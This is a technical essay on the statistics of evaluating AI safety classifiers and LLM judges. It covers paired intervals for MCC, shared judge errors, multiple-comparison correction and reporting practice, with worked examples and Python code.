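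Suppose the tolerance is 10%, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and people have labelled 200 outputs, of which 10 are failures. Then α′ is 13.5%. With 10,000 AI labels and known error rates, the system would pass if the judge flagged less than 12.9% of them. Because the error rates are estimates, the threshold falls to 10.6%, and 96% of the variance comes from the 200 human labels. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the rates the "Oracle Gap". By their criterion, if the true failure rate is 5%, testing the 200 human labels directly would have more power than using this judge, whose FPR would have to fall to about 2% before it helped. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot answers, prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their method, but their method shows how the judge errs.

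The method handles only pass/fail outcomes, but it can correct accuracy, and therefore micro MCC, because each grader's label is either right or wrong. The evaluator has to estimate, separately for each grader, how often the judge marks wrong labels as wrong and how often it marks correct labels as wrong. When the reference repeats 22 of B's errors, it marks as wrong all 52 of A's mistakes and 6.3% of A's correct labels, but only 72.5% of B's 80 mistakes and none of B's correct labels. Correcting with these rates gives the true error rates of 13% for A and 20% for B.

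Correcting both graders with a single confusion matrix for the reference would instead give R_Ks of about 0.77 for A and 0.84 for B. This slightly widens the reversed gap, because the correction assumes that the reference's mistakes are independent of the graders'. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes a judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. It lets these rates differ between groups of outputs, which would help if the groups separated B's errors from other items.

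### Estimating errors without human labels

Some methods try to infer the judges' error rates from their labels alone. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which treats the true label as unknown, gives each judge its own confusion matrix and assumes that judges err independently given the truth. With two labels, the product rule shows how this can work. If r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations between three judges' labels, and m₁ is the first judge's MCC against the truth, then r₁₂ = m₁m₂ and so on, which gives

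$$m_1=\sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

Three judges with true MCCs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have pairwise correlations of 0.56 (first and second), 0.48 (first and third) and 0.42 (second and third), and the formula recovers 0.8 for the first judge. If the second and third judges share errors that raise their correlation from 0.42 to 0.60, the formula gives 0.67, 0.84 and 0.72, so the best judge appears to be the worst. We can't detect this mistake from the data, because three unknowns can always be chosen to match three correlations.

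Adding judges allows some checks, but the results still depend on assumptions. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid–Skene labels were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than simple majority-vote labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that an error common to all judges cannot be identified from their scores unless we assume limits on the form the error can take.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, adds such restrictions. The model treats each judge's score as the sum of the true quality, an error that all judges share, and an independent error. Each reference set may also contain some of the shared error. Under this model, two judges and two reference sets are enough to work out how much of the shared error each set contains. But Sunkavalli examined two real panels, one of human raters and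 one of language models from six providers, and both failed a preliminary test of the model's assumptions. Sunkavalli also shows that if all the scores are ordered categories, the amount of shared error in each set can't be identified with any number of reference sets, so the method can't be used for labels such as safe, borderline and harmful.

Contradictions in models' answers can reveal some shared errors without human labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, neither contradicts itself, and the check misses their shared error. The check therefore gives a minimum rate of shared errors, which can be far below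 the real one.

### Choosing a reference from another family

An evaluator can at least avoid a reference model from the same company or family as one of the graders. This takes little effort, but it removes only part of the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family averaged an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. They also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

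Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation can make so little difference. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With error rates of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. Shared errors were slightly rarer between families with one type of classifier (8.9% versus 9.8%) and slightly more common with another (8.9% versus 8.4%). An accurate reference judge from a related family may therefore be better than a weak one from an unrelated family,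 but when comparing two graders, the most important requirement is that the reference judge isn't much closer to one than to the other.

Repeating the analysis with a second reference model is a useful check. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared GPT and Llama judges on the answers of 16 small language models to two sets of harmful prompts. The judges agreed on 75% of the answers to one set and 81% of the answers to the other, and their disagreements substantially changed the models' rankings. If A beats B under one reference but loses under the other, the evaluator needs human labels to tell which is better. A win under both references is more credible, but the references may still share errors.

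## What can be concluded from published scores of safety classifiers and AI graders?

Most evaluations of safety graders publish a score for each grader but no joint table, so readers can't compute the paired interval. But if an evaluation gives enough detail about each grader's mistakes, readers can work out how narrow or wide that interval could be.

### What recent evaluations report

A search of arXiv found no evaluation of a safety classifier or AI safety grader that reports an MCC with a confidence interval, though one may exist elsewhere. Classifier evaluations mostly use F1. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that tests classifiers against written safety policies, also reports recall and the false positive rate. Studies that compare AI judges with people tend to use agreement rates, Cohen's kappa or correlation, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). The judges agreed with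 experts on 66% to 96% of items in the 13 studies for which that review gives agreement rates.

Several recent evaluations use more than two labels. In *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 988 chatbot responses by severity, with 128 at level 1, 302 at level 2, 299 at level 3 and 259 at level 4. The set contains no safe responses, so it can't be used to measure how often a grader raises false alarms. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels for images, requests and responses. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checks AI judges against clinicians on four possible ratings. The table compares *SafeAtlas-VL* and the suicide risk paper with the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and the two-label benchmark in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026).

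| | Test items | Reference labels | Measures | Intervals | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (3 labels) | Public benchmarks and in-house sets, such as 1,412 prompts on political topics, 61% harmful | Mostly the benchmarks' own labels | F1, after merging to two labels | None in the score tables | Models and one test set |
| Wang and colleagues (5 labels) | 2,000 requests and 2,000 responses, both balanced, and 1,000 images | Combined verdicts of AI judges | Accuracy, macro F1, average error in levels | None in the score tables | Test items and models |
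| Bentley and colleagues (4 labels) | 90 conversations with five ratings each | Majority of three clinicians | Krippendorff's alpha | Yes, resampling conversations | Evaluation code |
| Hu (2 labels) | About 1,400, half of them harmful | Labels from seven benchmarks | Accuracy, macro F1, false alarms, misses | Yes, resampling items | Every model's decision on every item |

Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, is almost equal to kappa, and therefore to R_K, when two raters use the labels in the same proportions. Bentley and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' majority rating, and 0.77 among the clinicians. A majority rating is less noisy than one person's, so the higher alpha doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician.

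Resampling whole conversations may still give intervals that are too narrow, because the 90 conversations come from only ten simulated user profiles, each used nine times. A judge that misreads one profile may do so in all nine conversations with that profile.

Label frequencies can reveal a problem before anyone computes a score. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) found that an earlier version of that judge rated the chatbot's behaviour "best practice" 88% of the time, while clinicians did so 46% of the time. If both figures cover the same ratings, the two-class MCC for that label cannot exceed 0.34, even if the judge gave the label every time the clinicians did.

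Small validation samples are also common. *Chain of Risk* reports an average kappa between judges and human annotators of 0.71 on reasoning traces and 0.74 on final responses, based on 80 examples in total. For one judge and one annotator, even 80 evenly split examples would give an interval of roughly 0.71 ± 0.15.

F1 is the least helpful of these measures for a reader who wants an MCC. The largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode on the 1,412 political prompts, but its two-class MCC could be from 0.68 to 0.78, depending on how its mistakes divide between misses and false alarms. Readers can rebuild the whole two-class confusion matrix from recall, the false positive rate and the class counts. With more than two labels, they need the matrix itself, which is often missing because developers merge the labels first, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does with its policy categories.

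### Bounding the interval without the joint table

Suppose that only the separate confusion matrices of graders A and B are public. For micro MCC, the one missing quantity is q, the share of items on which exactly one grader is right. With d for the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference in micro MCC is

$$\frac{r}{r-1}\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}.$$

The confusion matrices limit q. Let e_Ak be the share of all items that belong to reference class k and that A labels wrongly, and define e_Bk in the same way for B. Then

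$$\sum_k|e_{Ak}-e_{Bk}|\;\le\;q\;\le\;\sum_k(e_{Ak}+e_{Bk}).$$

The lower limit applies when the graders' errors overlap as much as possible within each class, and the upper limit applies when the two graders never get the same item wrong. If their combined errors in a class outnumber its items, some overlap is unavoidable and the upper limit is lower. For A and B, these limits are the 28 and 132 items found earlier, so q lies between 0.07 and 0.33.

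R_K takes slightly more work. The separate matrices give V_A and V_B, so only the covariance C is unknown. Within each reference class, list A's item contributions and B's item contributions from highest to lowest. Pairing the two lists in order gives the largest possible C, and reversing one of them gives the smallest. These are the resulting 95% intervals for A minus B:

| | Greatest overlap | Actual joint table | No shared errors |
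|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Micro MCC | 0.067 to 0.143 | 0.049 to 0.161 | 0.021 to 0.189 |
| R_K | 0.073 to 0.151 | 0.052 to 0.172 | 0.023 to 0.201 |

All the intervals exclude zero, so a reader with only the two confusion matrices could still conclude that A is ahead. The ordinary unpaired interval for R_K, 0.031 to 0.193, assumes that the two scores are uncorrelated, so it is not the worst case.

The bounds account only for the unknown overlap and still assume independent items. Tamura and colleagues published only separate confusion matrices for the neural network and the dermatologists. With 2,000 independent answers, the widest possible interval for the difference in micro MCC would be 0.050 to 0.111. Using the ten tests as units gives an interval of 0.027 to 0.134, so the repeated images and the small number of dermatologists add more uncertainty here than the missing joint table.

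### A claimed improvement that does not hold up

Itaya and colleagues used this approach to check a published claim about classifiers that find enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. In 2021, Le and colleagues reported an MCC of 0.514 for their new classifier and 0.48 for an older one, EnhancerPred. The test set had 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences.

Itaya and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results from scratch, so they rebuilt each classifier's confusion matrix from its published sensitivity (the share of enhancers labelled correctly) and specificity (the share of other sequences labelled correctly). The new classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 71.2%, and EnhancerPred had 73.5% and 74.5%. They still did not know how many enhancers both classifiers missed (at most 40) or how many other sequences both wrongly flagged (at most 51).

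Itaya and colleagues computed the interval across the possible range of both unknowns, and it always included zero. From the published rates, the simple paired interval is −0.008 to 0.076 if the classifiers' errors overlap as much as possible, and −0.105 to 0.173 if they share no errors. The data therefore don't show that the new classifier is better, or that the two are equally good, since even the narrowest interval includes a lead of 0.07.

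The comparison with another older classifier, iEnhancer-EL, is less clear-cut. Its MCC was 0.46, and at the greatest overlap the interval for the difference is 0.006 to 0.101. But this result is fragile, because it requires the two classifiers to share at least 87 of the 90 errors that they could possibly share. (Itaya and colleagues place the significant cases where the classifiers share almost no missed enhancers. The published rates put them where the classifiers share nearly all of them, which is also where the variance is smallest.)

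### Two comparisons of safety classifiers

Hu asked language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items. Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% of benign items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-7B flagged 15.1% and missed 26.1%. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, these rates give MCCs of 0.666 for Gemma and 0.592 for Qwen. The confidence interval for the difference of 0.074 is 0.038 to 0.111 if the models' errors overlap as much as possible and 0.013 to 0.136 if they share no errors, so Gemma's MCC is higher in either case.

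That conclusion holds only for a balanced test. Gemma raises more false alarms, which lower MCC more when harmful items are rare. If each model kept the same error rates, Qwen would have the higher MCC whenever less than about a fifth of the items were harmful. With 2% harmful items, Qwen would score 0.22 and Gemma 0.20. For choosing a filter for ordinary chatbot traffic, this reversal probably matters more than the width of the interval.

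The bounds don't always show whether a difference is significant. Wang and colleagues report five-level accuracies of 71.50% for their largest guard model and 69.74% for the middle one, a difference of 0.022 in micro MCC. If both figures cover all 5,000 test items, the confidence interval is 0.017 to 0.027 when the models' errors overlap as much as possible and −0.005 to 0.049 when they share no errors. The difference is significant if both models are wrong on at least 9.2% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8.6%, and two sizes of one model trained on the same data almost certainly share more errors than that. The larger model therefore probably matches the reference labels better.

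I would not conclude anything about agreement with people from a 1.8-point lead on these reference labels, because AI judges supplied them. On 600 items that people also rated, the labels matched the most common human rating 52.5% of the time, while the largest guard model matched it 59.8% of the time. A grader that agrees with people more often than the labels do may lose points on items where it matches the human rating and the label does not.

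### Many graders on one leaderboard

Comparing k graders in pairs takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, so ten graders need 45. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, some differences will probably look significant by luck.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests m, the next by m − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the earlier value replaces it. The method doesn't require independent tests, which matters here because all the graders label the same items.

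Holm's correction can be applied to p-values based on the widest possible interval for each pair. Hu's main ranking has five models and therefore ten pairs. The three largest p-values are 0.001 (Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B), 0.018 (Gemma and Qwen) and 0.035 (Qwen and Mistral). Holm's method multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1, then raises any result that is smaller than the one before it, which gives 0.004, 0.036 and 0.036. All ten differences remain significant, so the order of the five models by MCC is fairly secure for these balanced items.

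In a case study in *evalci*, correcting for multiple comparisons changes which differences are significant. The study covers nine language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, for which only the accuracies were public. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and each would have been significant if tested alone. The case study used unpaired tests, so paired tests on the models' actual answers would probably distinguish more of the models.

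Holm's method adjusts p-values, not intervals. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons is a simple way to adjust the intervals. With ten comparisons, each interval then has 99.5% confidence and extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval for A minus B would widen from 0.052–0.172 to 0.026–0.198.

Evaluators don't always have to adjust for multiple comparisons. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives 95% intervals for individual contrasts and states that they are unadjusted. Such an interval is fine for a reader who chose that one comparison before seeing the results, but a reader who looks through all of them for the largest gap needs the adjustment.

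### Choosing a version on the test set

Developers often try several prompts or thresholds and report the one with the best test score. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of grader A on the 400 items, and the standard error of the difference between any two is 0.0305, as for A and B. The best of the ten will score about 0.033 above their average by luck. The chance that it shows a significant lead over an equally good rival is about 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single version. The score would be inflated less if the versions rarely disagreed with each other. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt to fix observed errors can inflate it more, because each new version fits these particular items better.

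Holm's correction helps only if the developer counts every version tried. A safer method is to choose the version on separate development items and run it once on the test set. Wang and colleagues similarly set their score thresholds on validation data.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that selecting the better result on each benchmark can change which model scores higher. According to a table note, its average F1 on seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever of strict and loose mode scored better on each one. The largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0 this way, ahead of 87.0 for its closest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. It averages 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, both below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's average.

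The Qwen Team have a reasonable argument for switching modes, since the benchmarks follow different safety policies and a user could pick the mode that suits their own. That would justify choosing a mode based on each benchmark's written policy or on separate data, but not on the test scores. The choice makes little difference on the seven English response benchmarks, where the model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 83.9 using the better mode for each benchmark. The best rival averages 79.9.

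### Software

No package in these sources computes a paired interval for R_K directly. The Python library scikit-learn calculates R_K but gives no interval. Itaya and colleagues provide free R code for MCC intervals, including paired ones, but only for two classes. *evalci* offers paired tests, clustered intervals and Holm's correction, but it works with average scores, and its listed methods don't include MCC.

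Evaluators can get around this by turning R_K into an average. Subtract the mean from a grader's item contributions and add its R_K to every item. The resulting item scores average exactly R_K, and their paired differences have the right standard error. This Python code does so for labels numbered from 0 to r − 1, stored as NumPy arrays:

```python
import numpy as np

def rk_scores(grader, reference, r):
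    a = np.bincount(grader, minlength=r) / len(grader)
    b = np.bincount(reference, minlength=r) / len(reference)
    Da, Db = 1 - a @ a, 1 - b @ b
    root = np.sqrt(Da * Db)
    right = (grader == reference).astype(float)
    rk = (right.mean() - a @ b) / root
    u = (right - b[grader] - a[reference]) / root
    u += rk * (a[grader] / Da + b[reference] / Db)
    return rk + u - u.mean()

diff = rk_scores(A, ref, 3) - rk_scores(B, ref, 3)
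gap, se = diff.mean(), diff.std() / np.sqrt(len(diff))
```

On the 400-item example, the code reproduces the gap of 0.112 and the standard error of 0.0305. Software for average scores, including software that accounts for clusters, can take these item scores as input, but its permutation tests would be only approximate.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per item, containing:

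- an item number, and the request, conversation or user that the item came from
- the reference label, and whether a person or a model supplied it
- each grader's original label on each run, before any merging

The file doesn't need to include the text of the items, so evaluators can withhold dangerous prompts and still let others compute every interval described here. Hu released decisions at this level of detail, so readers can replace the bounds for Gemma and Qwen with an exact paired interval.

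If the rows have to stay private and the items are independent, the joint table is enough. It fits in an appendix even with five labels. If the items are related, the evaluator should also give the clustered standard error of the difference, because readers can't calculate it from the counts. A report should at least include a separate confusion matrix for each classifier or grader.

The report should also give the formula for its MCC, since the name alone can be ambiguous. Readers also need to know whether the evaluator fixed the class counts in advance, how many graders and versions they tried, and whether they used the test items to choose any.
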